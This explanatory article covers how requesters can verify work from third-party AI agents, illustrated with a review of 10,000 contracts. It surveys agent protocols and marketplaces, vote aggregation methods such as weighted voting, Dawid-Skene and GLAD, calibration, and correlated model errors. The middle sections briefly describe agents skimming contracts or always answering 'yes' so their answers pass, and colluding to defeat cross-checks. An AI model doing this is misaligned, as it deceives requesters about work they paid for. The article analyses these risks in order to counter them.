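# Quality control and accountability when work is split across markets of AI agents

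## How work is split and sold among AI agents

Crowdsourcing means cutting a large job into small paid tasks and offering them online to anyone who wants to do them. Its best-known marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005. A company with fifty thousand photographs to label can post them there at a few cents each and have hundreds of strangers label them. The requester is the party that wants the whole job done and pays for it. The platform is the marketplace that matches tasks to workers and keeps their records.

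The requester knows very little about these workers beyond an account number and a record of past work, and nobody watches them do the task. Checking every answer would cost about as much as doing the job in-house. Some workers are careful and good at the task, some are careful but bad at it, and some click at random, because random answers earn the same few cents as careful ones until somebody notices. Researchers have spent two decades developing ways to get reliable results from such workers, mostly by comparing their answers with each other or with known answers, and by tying pay to the comparison.

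AI agents now do this kind of piecework too. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can plan, use tools such as a search engine or a spreadsheet, and complete a task with little supervision. A firm that runs all its agents itself can at least inspect their instructions and logs. If some of the agents belong to other companies and the firm chose them by price and rating, it is in roughly the same position as the Mechanical Turk requester.

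### Ten thousand contracts

Suppose a firm has 10,000 contracts with suppliers, and its finance director wants to know how much the firm will owe next year if nobody cancels anything. Some agents answer yes-or-no questions about each contract, such as "does it renew automatically?". Others extract sums, for instance the annual fee. Others add up the firm's total exposure. Write $r_i = 1$ if contract $i$ renews automatically and $r_i = 0$ if it does not, and let $s_i$ be the sum the firm owes on renewal. Then the exposure is

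$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} r_i s_i.$$

Decomposition means splitting a job into pieces that different workers can do and check separately. Some of the pieces here are harder to check than others. A yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, but a sum can be off by a few dollars or by a factor of a thousand. Nobody can look up the correct value of $E$ because no document contains it.

The ground truth for a piece of work is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A lawyer could establish it for the renewal question in perhaps ten minutes per contract. All 10,000 contracts would take nearly 1,700 hours, and the firm is hiring agents to avoid paying for that time.

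Six parties have a hand in the job, and they observe quite different parts of it.

| Party | Role in the contract review | What it can observe | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The firm that wants the total and pays for it | Its own contracts, the finished result, the bill | Which agent did which piece, and how carefully |
| Orchestrator | The software or firm that splits the job, hands out the pieces and joins the results | Every instruction sent and every answer returned | How an outside agent reached its answer, or whether it hired someone else |
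| Platform | The marketplace where the orchestrator finds agents | Prices, payments and ratings across many requesters | Whether the answers were right |
| Operator | The person or company that runs a worker agent and collects its pay | Its agent's instructions, tools and logs, and which model it uses | Other operators' answers, the rest of the job, how the model was trained |
| Worker agent | The program that reads the contracts | The piece it received and whatever its tools return | The other pieces, and often the purpose of the whole |
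| Model developer | The company that trained the underlying language model | The training data and methods | Which job a request belongs to, and how the job turned out |

One company can hold several of these roles, and real chains can be longer. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, adds tool providers and the companies that manage agents' digital wallets, and notes that each may depend on someone else's cloud services or software.

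### What is in use in late 2026

An orchestrator and the outside agent it hires need a common format for requests and results. The main candidate is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025 for delegating tasks between different vendors' agents. However, in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) counted only 5 of 22 AI firms using it. In August 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for shared agent standards (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

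A2A standardises four things, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent card is a short file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a status. Agents exchange messages during the work, and an artifact is the finished product. In the contract review, a card might list the extraction of payment terms, the task might cover contracts 1 to 500, and the artifact would be a table of 500 sums. The protocol itself gives the orchestrator no view of the other agent's work and no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. A2A's designers chose this because companies will not connect their agents if doing so exposes how the agents work.

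Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into a related limit when they used A2A to connect three specialist agents to the company's in-house assistant. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (the record of where each fact came from) for a second person to check an answer. The engineers would still choose A2A again. But Eon was connecting its own agents, so someone could go and look at the source. A firm that receives "renews: yes" from a stranger's agent, without the clause behind it, has no colleague to ask for the source.

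Agents using A2A also need a separate directory to find agents they don't already know. An agent can read another's card only if it has the address or name, as Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* explains. ERC-8004 is one such directory, a set of public registries on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls). It went live in January 2026 with one registry for agents' identities and another for clients' ratings. Its designers also specified a third, for independent checks of the work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all 173,473 registrations made on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service. The registry for checking work was not running on any of the three.

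By August the total had reached 386,665 identities on 26 networks, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its August figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than Xiong and colleagues' May figures, so the two studies can't have counted quite the same thing. Registrations are a poor guide to how many agents are working. They are an even poorer guide to contract review, because 67% of the agents with a usable description advertised trading and related financial services.

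Proper marketplaces have also opened. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched OKX AI on 30 June 2026, after a closed trial with 50 service providers, according to 24matins' *Des agents IA sur la blockchain* (2026). Developers list agents with prices, and agents post work for other agents to take. For complex jobs, the buyer's money sits in escrow until delivery, and for standard services the buyer pays per call. Each agent has a single identity that builds a reputation across both kinds of work, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). The early offerings were narrow. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* lists a security check for crypto wallets, a market-data feed that charges by the query, and a partner that supplies dispute resolution. OKX's marketing chief said the company is aiming at crypto developers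 and solo entrepreneurs, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

Sometimes the worker at the end of the chain is a person. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 postings on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, and traced 32.7% of them to automated channels.

It is hard to establish how much money changes hands. Coinbase, Google, Visa and a partnership of Stripe and Tempo Labs each back a payment protocol for agents, and Coinbase's x402 carries by far the most traffic, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). x402 lets a program pay for a single web request in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers peg them to a currency such as the dollar. Because the payments are public, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) could examine all 136.7 million x402 payments made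 on the Base blockchain over 280 days to June 2026, which totalled $44.1 million. In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, which may be fakery or a payment company's internal bookkeeping. Of the $44.1 million, at most $20.3 million could be independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name.

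The lower figure surely misses some real customers, but even the upper figure is tiny for a market with hundreds of thousands of registered sellers, which mostly sell data and software access at a few cents a call. A firm with 10,000 contracts to review today would more likely go to a single vendor, or run its own orchestrator and hire a few outside agents, than post the job on an open market. The systems for hiring agents work, but few people yet use them for tasks where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

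### Proposals and simulations

Much of the writing on agent markets describes things that exist only as experiments or have not been built. Subcontracting is partly an exception, because OKX AI already lets agents post work for other agents, but there is little evidence on how often they do so for complicated tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for how an agent should choose between doing a task itself, passing it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, hiring an outside agent it already trusts, and trying a new one. The options differ in cost and in how much confidence the agent can have in them. For example, an extraction agent that receives a scanned contract in Portuguese might hire a translation agent, which might hire a text-recognition agent, and the requester would see only the final number.

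Simulations fill some of the gap. In *Diagon* (2026), an experimental market, agents receive tasks they aren't allowed to do themselves, so they have to hire each other through sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AI-Work, a simulated gig economy in which agents compete on price and reputation. Such experiments can show how a particular set of rules affects particular agents, but not what paying customers will ask for.

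*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, was published before either OKX AI or ERC-8004 opened. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, and classifies these economies by origin and permeability. The origin is intentional if somebody designs the economy for a purpose, and emergent if it grows unplanned as firms adopt agents. Permeability is how much events inside the sandbox economy can affect the human economy outside, and vice versa. A perfectly sealed market would be useless. If a market were unplanned and fully permeable, its agents would simply be taking part in the existing economy.

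The proposal predicts roughly that last case by default, with a vast and highly permeable agent economy that nobody decided to create. The worry is that a failure among agents could spread to the rest of the economy, much as automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that happened faster than people could react. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want people to design the markets in advance. They suggest auctions to allocate resources fairly, "mission economies" that direct agents' work towards a public goal, and perhaps a separate currency for agents, with supervised exchange into ordinary money as a buffer. They concede that a serious obstacle is that no single actor controls permeability, because it results from what everyone does at once. Lowering it therefore takes coordination among parties who each gain from connecting.

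As of late 2026, half of the prediction has come true. OKX AI and x402 both settle in stablecoins that people can exchange for dollars, so these markets are barely separate from the ordinary economy. Judging by the payment figures above, they are not yet "vast". If they grow as predicted, there is still time to set rules before much depends on these markets.

### What the requester cannot see

A requester who hires unfamiliar agents does not know how capable they are, how hard they try, or whether they fail on the same tasks.

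Ability is the chance that an agent gets a particular kind of item right when it makes a proper attempt. An agent may be excellent at renewal clauses and poor at fee tables that run over two pages. Its card won't show this difference, because the operator wrote the card.

An able worker can still cut corners. Strategic low effort means doing less work than the requester paid for while giving answers that are likely to pass. A crowd worker does this by clicking answers without reading. An operator can do it by running a cheaper model than the one it advertised, or by giving the agent only the first five pages of each contract. If the task is to check whether contracts renew automatically, and most do, an agent that always answers "yes" will be right often enough to avoid suspicion for some time.

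An AI agent may also take a shortcut that its operator did not intend. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that AI agents optimise for something, but that training leaves even their designers unsure what. An agent whose training rewarded plausible-looking answers may skim a contract even though a full reading was paid for. The payment goes to the operator, so it changes what the agent does only if the operator notices the skimming and can correct it.

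How well voting corrects errors depends on whether agents make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each get the renewal question wrong on 500 of the 10,000 contracts. A majority vote corrects every mistake if each agent is wrong about different contracts. If all three are wrong about the same 500, every vote is unanimous, and the 500 wrong verdicts look the same as the 9,500 right ones. Conditional independence is the assumption that, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing about one worker's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Errors are correlated when workers tend to make mistakes on the same items and in the same direction. This can happen without any coordination, for example when a contract "continues from year to year" but never uses the word "renew". It can also result from collusion, where workers or their operators coordinate to defeat checks that compare workers with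 each other.

### How agents differ from crowd workers

Everything in the last few paragraphs also applied to people on Mechanical Turk. Agents differ in degree, first because an operator can copy them. One operator can list the same agent under fifty names at almost no cost, so an orchestrator that sends a contract to five agents may be sending it to the same program five times. Public payment records don't establish whether the agents have separate operators because, as Ling and colleagues stress, nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a wallet.

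Agents can also run many jobs at once. When 10,000 contracts are split among crowd workers, one worker's misunderstanding affects only the small share that worker reads. A single agent can read all 10,000 in an afternoon and repeat the same mistake throughout. But the requester can also have one agent redo a batch, or have a second agent do the whole job again, for far less than a second crowd would charge.

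A worker's record is supposed to predict how well they will do the next job. People usually tire or improve gradually, but an operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name and rating. If the operator rents the model, the developer may change it without the operator noticing. An agent's rating may therefore reflect the work of a model it no longer uses.

Shared training is probably the most far-reaching difference between AI agents and human crowd workers. Crowd workers in different countries have different schooling and blind spots, but agents from rival operators may run on the same developer's model, and even models from different developers have learned from much of the same text. The requester can't count on getting variety by hiring from several companies, and an agent's card doesn't have to name its model.

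An AI agent's operator can log every document the agent opened, every tool it used and everything it passed on, a record that requesters of human piecework did not have. This record, called a trace, would often show whether the agent opened a particular page. But the operator holds the trace, and the A2A protocol does not require the operator to share it, so a requester who wants traces has to negotiate for access before the work begins.

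## Combining answers from unreliable workers

A requester who doesn't trust any single worker can ask several of them the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents read each contract, and each gets the renewal question right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which happens with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5 = 0.309+0.360+0.168 = 0.837,$$

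or about 84%. Across the 10,000 contracts, the number of wrong answers falls from about 3,000 to about 1,630, and the requester pays five times as much for the reading. Eleven agents per contract would get 92% right. The arithmetic also runs the other way. If each of the five agents is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so asking more of them makes things worse.

Real crowds mix good and bad workers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the majority of a very large crowd is still right. In the worst case, where the bad workers are always wrong, good workers who are right 70% of the time must make up more than 71% of the crowd.

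All of this assumes conditional independence. Let $Y$ be the correct answer for an item (1 for yes, 0 for no) and let $J_1,\dots,J_K$ be the answers of $K$ workers. The assumption, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) write it in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, is

$$P(J_1,\dots,J_K \mid Y)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(J_k\mid Y).$$

The agents' mistakes have to be unrelated among the contracts that renew, and separately among those that don't. Their answers will still resemble each other, because they all depend on what the contract says.

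### Weighting votes by accuracy

A majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. If the requester knows how accurate each worker is, Bayes' rule gives a better way to count. Let $\pi$ be the share of contracts that renew and $p_k$ the accuracy of worker $k$, and assume for now that each worker is equally accurate on both kinds of contract. A "yes" from worker $k$ is $p_k/(1-p_k)$ times as likely if the contract renews as if it doesn't. Under conditional independence these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

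$$\ln(\text{odds that the contract renews})=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_{k} v_k w_k,\qquad w_k=\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

Here $v_k$ is $+1$ if worker $k$ answered yes and $-1$ if no. Each worker's vote is weighted by $w_k$, the log of the odds that the worker is right.

A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of $\ln 9 = 2.20$. A worker at 60% has a weight of $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$, so the 90% worker outvotes two of them, whose combined weight is 0.81. If half of all contracts renew, and the 90% worker answers yes while the other two answer no, the odds are $9/(1.5\times1.5)=4$ to 1 that the contract renews. Six workers at 60% would be needed to outvote the one at 90%. A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is right 30% of the time has a negative weight. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a worker who is right 30% of the time is exactly as useful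 as one who is right 70% of the time, because the requester can reverse the answers.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that no other rule for combining the answers does better than the weighted vote, provided that the accuracies are known, the mistakes are conditionally independent and the possible answers are equally common to begin with. They shuffle the answer labels to meet the last condition. If all the workers are equally accurate, the best rule is a plain majority vote. The weighted vote also beats the best single worker, unless that worker's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. In the example above, the 90% worker's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two workers' combined 0.81, so the result is always the 90% worker's answer. Paying for the other two tells the requester how confident to be in that answer, but doesn't improve it.

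The difficulty is that the requester usually doesn't know the accuracies.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Several observers may record the same fact about a patient in medical records, with no known true answer to score them against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating each observer's error rates without that answer.

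For a yes-or-no question, a worker's error pattern consists of two numbers: how often the worker is right when the truth is yes, and how often when the truth is no. An agent that always answers "yes" scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The algorithm alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the error patterns, using each to improve the other. The table below shows an example with five agents, A to E, and eight contracts. The last three columns give the estimated probability that each contract renews.

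| Contract | A | B | C | D | E | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 80% | 97% | >99% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 80% | 97% | >99% |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 80% | 97% | >99% |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 99% | >99% |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | no | 20% | 5% | <1% |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | no | 20% | 5% | <1% |
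| 7 | no | no | no | no | yes | 20% | 5% | <1% |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 60% | 34% | 7% |

1. **Guess the answers.** The starting guess is the share of agents that answered yes. A majority vote would stop here and record that contract 8 renews.

2. **Estimate each agent's error pattern.** The starting probabilities add up to 4.6, so the algorithm treats the table as containing 4.6 renewing contracts and 3.4 others. Agent A answered yes on contracts 1 to 4, whose probabilities add up to 3.4, so A's estimated accuracy on renewing contracts is $3.4/4.6=74\%$. The same sum for the other contracts gives 82%. Agent B has the same figures. Agents C, D and E also get 74% on renewing contracts, but only 53% on the others.

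3. **Re-estimate the answers.** For contract 8, the algorithm compares how well each possible truth explains the five answers. If the contract renews, A and B are wrong and the others are right, which gives $0.575\times0.261^2\times0.739^3=0.0158$, where 0.575 is the estimated share of renewing contracts. If it doesn't renew, the figure is $0.425\times0.824^2\times0.471^3=0.0300$. The probability of renewal is therefore $0.0158/(0.0158+0.0300)$, or 34%.

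4. **Repeat until the numbers settle.** After another round, contract 8 is at 7%, and it goes on falling towards zero. In the end, A and B have perfect scores, while C, D and E are right on 75% of the renewing contracts and 50% of the others.

The algorithm overrules the three-to-two majority on contract 8 because the yes votes from C, D and E are weak evidence: each of them disagreed with every other worker on two other contracts.

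It may seem strange that agreement alone can reveal who is accurate. A smaller case shows why it can. Suppose three agents have accuracies $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the same on both kinds of contract. If $r_{12}$ is how often the first two agree, conditional independence implies that $2r_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$, and likewise for the other pairs. That makes three equations with three unknowns. Say the agents agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time (first with second, first with third, second with third). Then

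$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,$$

so $2p_1-1$ is either $0.8$ or $-0.8$, and the first agent is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

Agreement rates can't show whether most agents are right or wrong, because if every agent gave the opposite answer, they would agree exactly as often. Dawid-Skene has the same ambiguity. The usual solution is to start from the majority vote, which leads to the right result only if most workers are better than chance. Suppose the agents were asked whether a contract renews automatically, and most misread the question as whether it ends automatically. The algorithm would then produce the opposite of the correct answers and give its lowest scores to the agents that had read the question properly.

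The algorithm's other weak point is that it assumes the workers are independent. A and B earned their perfect scores partly by agreeing with each other. If they were one program listed under two names, their agreement would be very little evidence that they were right, but the algorithm would still give them perfect scores.

### Difficult items and the number of workers

In the Dawid-Skene model, a worker is as likely to fail on a one-page contract with a clear renewal clause as on a badly scanned one with three amendments. GLAD, a method that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a number for each item. The probability that worker $k$ gets item $i$ right is

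$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k\beta_i}},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the worker's ability and $\beta_i$, always positive, is how easy the item is. A worker with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with $\beta=1$, and 60% of the time on one with $\beta=0.2$. If good workers split on an item, GLAD can conclude that the item is hard, where Dawid-Skene would have to mark some of them down. But even the hardest item in this model is only a coin toss for a capable worker. A contract worded so that most capable readers get it wrong doesn't fit.

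How many workers should read each contract? Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, ask for the smallest number of paid answers that achieves a given reliability. The answer depends on a measure of the crowd's quality, $q$, the average of $(2p_k-1)^2$ over workers. It is 0 for pure guessers, 0.16 for workers at 70% and 0.64 for workers at 90%, so one worker at 90% is worth roughly four at 70%. To bring the error rate down to $\varepsilon$, the number of workers per item has to grow in proportion to

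$$\frac{1}{q}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Cutting errors from 10% to 1% thus takes about twice as many workers, and so does halving the quality of the crowd. Plain majority voting can need far more. If a fraction $q$ of the workers is always right and the rest guess at random, the number of workers it needs grows as $1/q^2$, because the few reliable votes have to outweigh the random variation in the others. When one worker in five is always right, majority voting needs about five times as many answers as a good weighting scheme.

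Karger and colleagues' scheme assigns items to workers in advance, and they show that no other scheme can beat it by more than a constant factor. That includes adaptive schemes, in which the requester looks at early answers before deciding where to spend the rest of the budget. Their model assumes that workers come and go, so the requester can't send hard items back to a worker who has proved reliable. They conclude that adaptive schemes need a dependable reputation system to reach their full potential.

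### What happened with human workers

In the best-known early test, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid non-experts on Mechanical Turk to do five language tasks for which expert answers already existed, including rating emotions in text, judging how similar two words are and putting events in order. The task most like the renewal question was textual entailment, deciding whether one statement follows from another text. It had 800 pairs of texts with ten judgments on each, from a pool of 164 people (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*). *Cheap and Fast* found high agreement between the non-experts and the experts on all five tasks. This is good evidence that combining cheap answers works for short texts, but a forty-page contract gives readers many more chances to make mistakes and more reason to skim.

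In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis asked whether someone collecting training data for machine learning should buy a second answer for an old item or a first answer for a new one. They found that repeated answers help when individual answers are noisy, though not always, and that choosing which items to repeat is generally better than repeating everything. The firm with the contracts has less freedom because it needs an answer for all 10,000, but it can still accept the answer for contract 4, where everyone agreed, and buy more answers for contract 8.

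### Panels of language models

Researchers now apply the same methods to panels of language models, mostly models that act as judges, meaning that they grade the output of other programs. Ai and colleagues tested panels of four models from different developers on preference judgments (which of two answers is better), on multiple-choice exam questions and on predicting which mothers would drop out of a health programme. They estimated each model's accuracy from agreement rates, as in the three-agent calculation above, and weighted the votes accordingly. The results for the strongest panel were:

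| Test | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no known answers | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference judgments (UltraFeedback) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Programme dropout (ARMMAN) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Weighting beat majority vote each time, but by 1.5 points at most. On the exam questions, the requester would have done better to hire only the best model, though identifying it requires some questions with known answers. The gains were larger in panels with weaker models, up to 14 points. All of these models were old by late 2026, and the gain from combining current ones could be very different.

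The agreement rates that Ai and colleagues used are a form of second-order information, meaning information about how one worker's answer predicts another's. An older method that also uses second-order information is "surprisingly popular" voting. People give their own answer and predict what others will answer, and the answer that turns out more common than predicted is chosen. The idea is that people who know an unusual fact also know that most others will get it wrong. Ai and colleagues found that replacing the predictions with agreement rates between models does worse than a plain majority vote. An inverted version, based on what the prediction would have been if the other models had answered differently, does better.

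When there are two possible answers, the surprisingly popular rule and the inverted rule are both weighted votes. Each model's weight depends on the average of $2r-1$ across the other models, where $r is how often it agrees with each of them. The weight is 1 minus that average under the surprisingly popular rule and 1 plus that average under the inverted rule. Models that agree more with the others are usually more accurate, so the surprisingly popular rule tends to give the best models the least weight. In a simulation with four agents that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the surprisingly popular rule got 79.9% of yes-or-no items right, the majority rule 85.1% and the inverted rule 90.5%. None of the weights was large enough to overturn a three-to-one vote, so the rules differed only on two-to-two ties, which the majority rule settled by coin toss. A requester with four agents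 could get much of the benefit by hiring a fifth.

Dawid-Skene can lose its advantage over a plain average when batches are small. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested it on a panel of five models that graded summaries, dialogue and translations, and measured how closely the combined grades matched the human ranking of the items (1 is a perfect match). With all 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene scored 0.555 and the plain average 0.521. With random batches of 50, the scores were 0.529 and 0.526, and on translations Dawid-Skene fell slightly below the average. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate a table of 25 numbers for each judge, and 50 items are too few for that. Ahn's own method, also called AGORA, describes each judge with five numbers and kept its lead, at 0.550. A yes-or-no question needs only two numbers per agent, so the full contract review has plenty of data, but an operator who joins late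 and reads 50 contracts is still hard to assess.

Known answers help more than any of these refinements. Li combined the verdicts of 38 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. Majority voting was correct 70.4% of the time and Dawid-Skene 70.9%. Li also used half of the pairs as known answers and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy was 73.9% when Li used the known answers to set log-odds weights, and 80.3% when Li used them to find the three best judges and kept only those.

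That last figure conflicts with the theory. If the judges' mistakes were conditionally independent and their accuracies well measured, discarding 35 judges couldn't improve the result, because the weighted vote would already be the best rule. Errors in the estimated accuracies may explain some of the gap. Most of it probably arose because many of the weaker judges made the same mistakes, which the weighted vote counted as separate pieces of evidence.

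Even a few known answers can help a requester decide how much weight to give each model's vote. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, had several models answer competition mathematics problems many times and took a vote. Repeated sampling from a single model converges on that model's most common answer, right or wrong. The best single model levelled off at 90.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, while a mixture with ideal weights reached 93.3%, or one more of the 30 problems. With weights learned from five known answers, the mixture came close to the best single model, which the requester could otherwise have identified only by luck. Weights learned on the 2024 exam also carried over fairly well to the 2025 exam, where 106 of 165 three-model mixtures matched or beat their strongest member. They also saved money by stopping as soon as the answers agreed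 convincingly. On a set of easier problems, an average of three samples did as well as a fixed ten.

### Can the requester trust the stated confidence?

These methods return a probability with each answer, so the firm might accept every answer above 99% and send the remaining contracts to a lawyer. This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. If 5,000 answers have a stated confidence of 99% but only 90% are right, the firm will expect 50 mistakes and get 500.

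The share of votes for the majority answer tends to understate the probability that it is right. With five independent workers who are each right 70% of the time, and equal numbers of yes and no contracts, a four-to-one vote suggests an 80% chance of being right, but the true chance is 93%. Dawid-Skene tends to be overconfident. In the table above, it reached certainty about contract 8 from 40 answers because it treats its estimates of the agents' accuracy as exact.

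Singer and colleagues' calibration study found both patterns across 39 sets of human answers. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 12 percentage points for majority voting and nearly 14 for Dawid-Skene and GLAD. Panels made up of eleven mostly small language models showed the same two tendencies. (The paper's text and its results table disagree on the size of the gap for these panels, so only the direction is safe to use.)

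A set of known answers can correct much of this. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, with $T$ chosen to fit the known answers. With $T=2$, a stated 99% becomes 91%. On the human data, scaling cut Dawid-Skene's average gap from 13.6 points to 5.9. Majority voting's gap fell only from 12.0 to 10.6, partly because a unanimous vote stays at 100% whatever $T$ is. Averaging the two methods' probabilities before scaling gave a gap of 8.5. Scaling never changes which answer is most probable, so it would help the firm choose which contracts to send to the lawyer but would not reduce the number of wrong answers before the lawyer's review.

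*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes estimating the reliability of a single panel decision without known answers, by modelling how much the verdicts vary with the item, the judge and small perturbations. This should catch decisions that could easily have gone the other way, but it is less clear how it would catch a mistake that the whole panel makes every time. In a three-judge example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, a vote weighted using each judge's correct accuracy almost certainly gives the wrong answer, because the judges' votes depend on each other.

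## When workers make the same mistakes

Averaging several workers' estimates cancels their errors only as far as the errors differ. Suppose $n$ agents estimate what a contract will cost next year. Their errors average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared error), and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $r$. If $r=0$, one agent's error doesn't help predict another's. If $r=1$, they all make exactly the same error. The variance of the average estimate is

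$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

An average of $m$ independent agents would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, so the $n$ agents are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. This is the effective number of opinions. If $r$ is positive, it can never exceed $1/r$, however many agents the requester hires.

Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to $3/(1+2\times0.77)=1.18$ independent forecasters. A thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.3. Some of this correlation doesn't reflect shared mistakes, though, because Spiro measured error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who both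 rightly say 60% have the same error whatever happens.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes. Suppose five agents vote on whether each contract renews. Three are copies of one model under different names, which always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time. The other two are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to each other's and to the copies'. The copies win every vote, so the panel is right 80% of the time. A requester who believed that all five were independent would expect the panel to be right 97% of the time. On 10,000 contracts, the panel would make 2,000 mistakes instead of the expected 300 or so. The average correlation over the ten pairs is 0.3, which gives an effective number of 2.3, but the vote is only as accurate as a single copy.

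Dawid-Skene doesn't help here, because it treats the copies' agreement as evidence of accuracy. It scores the copies at 100% and each of the better agents at 74%, which is how often each one agrees with the copies ($0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2$). Payment schemes that score workers against each other can reward copies for the same reason. If the requester knew about the copies and counted them as one vote, the panel would be right 95% of the time.

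### How often models fail together

Separately developed models aren't copies of each other, but their errors may still overlap. If two agents both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, they must give the same answer, so all that matters is how often they fail on the same contracts. If they are extracting a fee, it also matters whether they report the same wrong sum, because two different sums would alert the orchestrator that at least one is wrong.

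*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests. In a public collection of results from 349 models on 12,032 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. In a second public collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

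In the smaller collection, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, it rose by more than 13. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

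If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, the measure divides the extra agreement by the most extra agreement possible, which gives $0.09/0.18=0.5$. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. On both test sets, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

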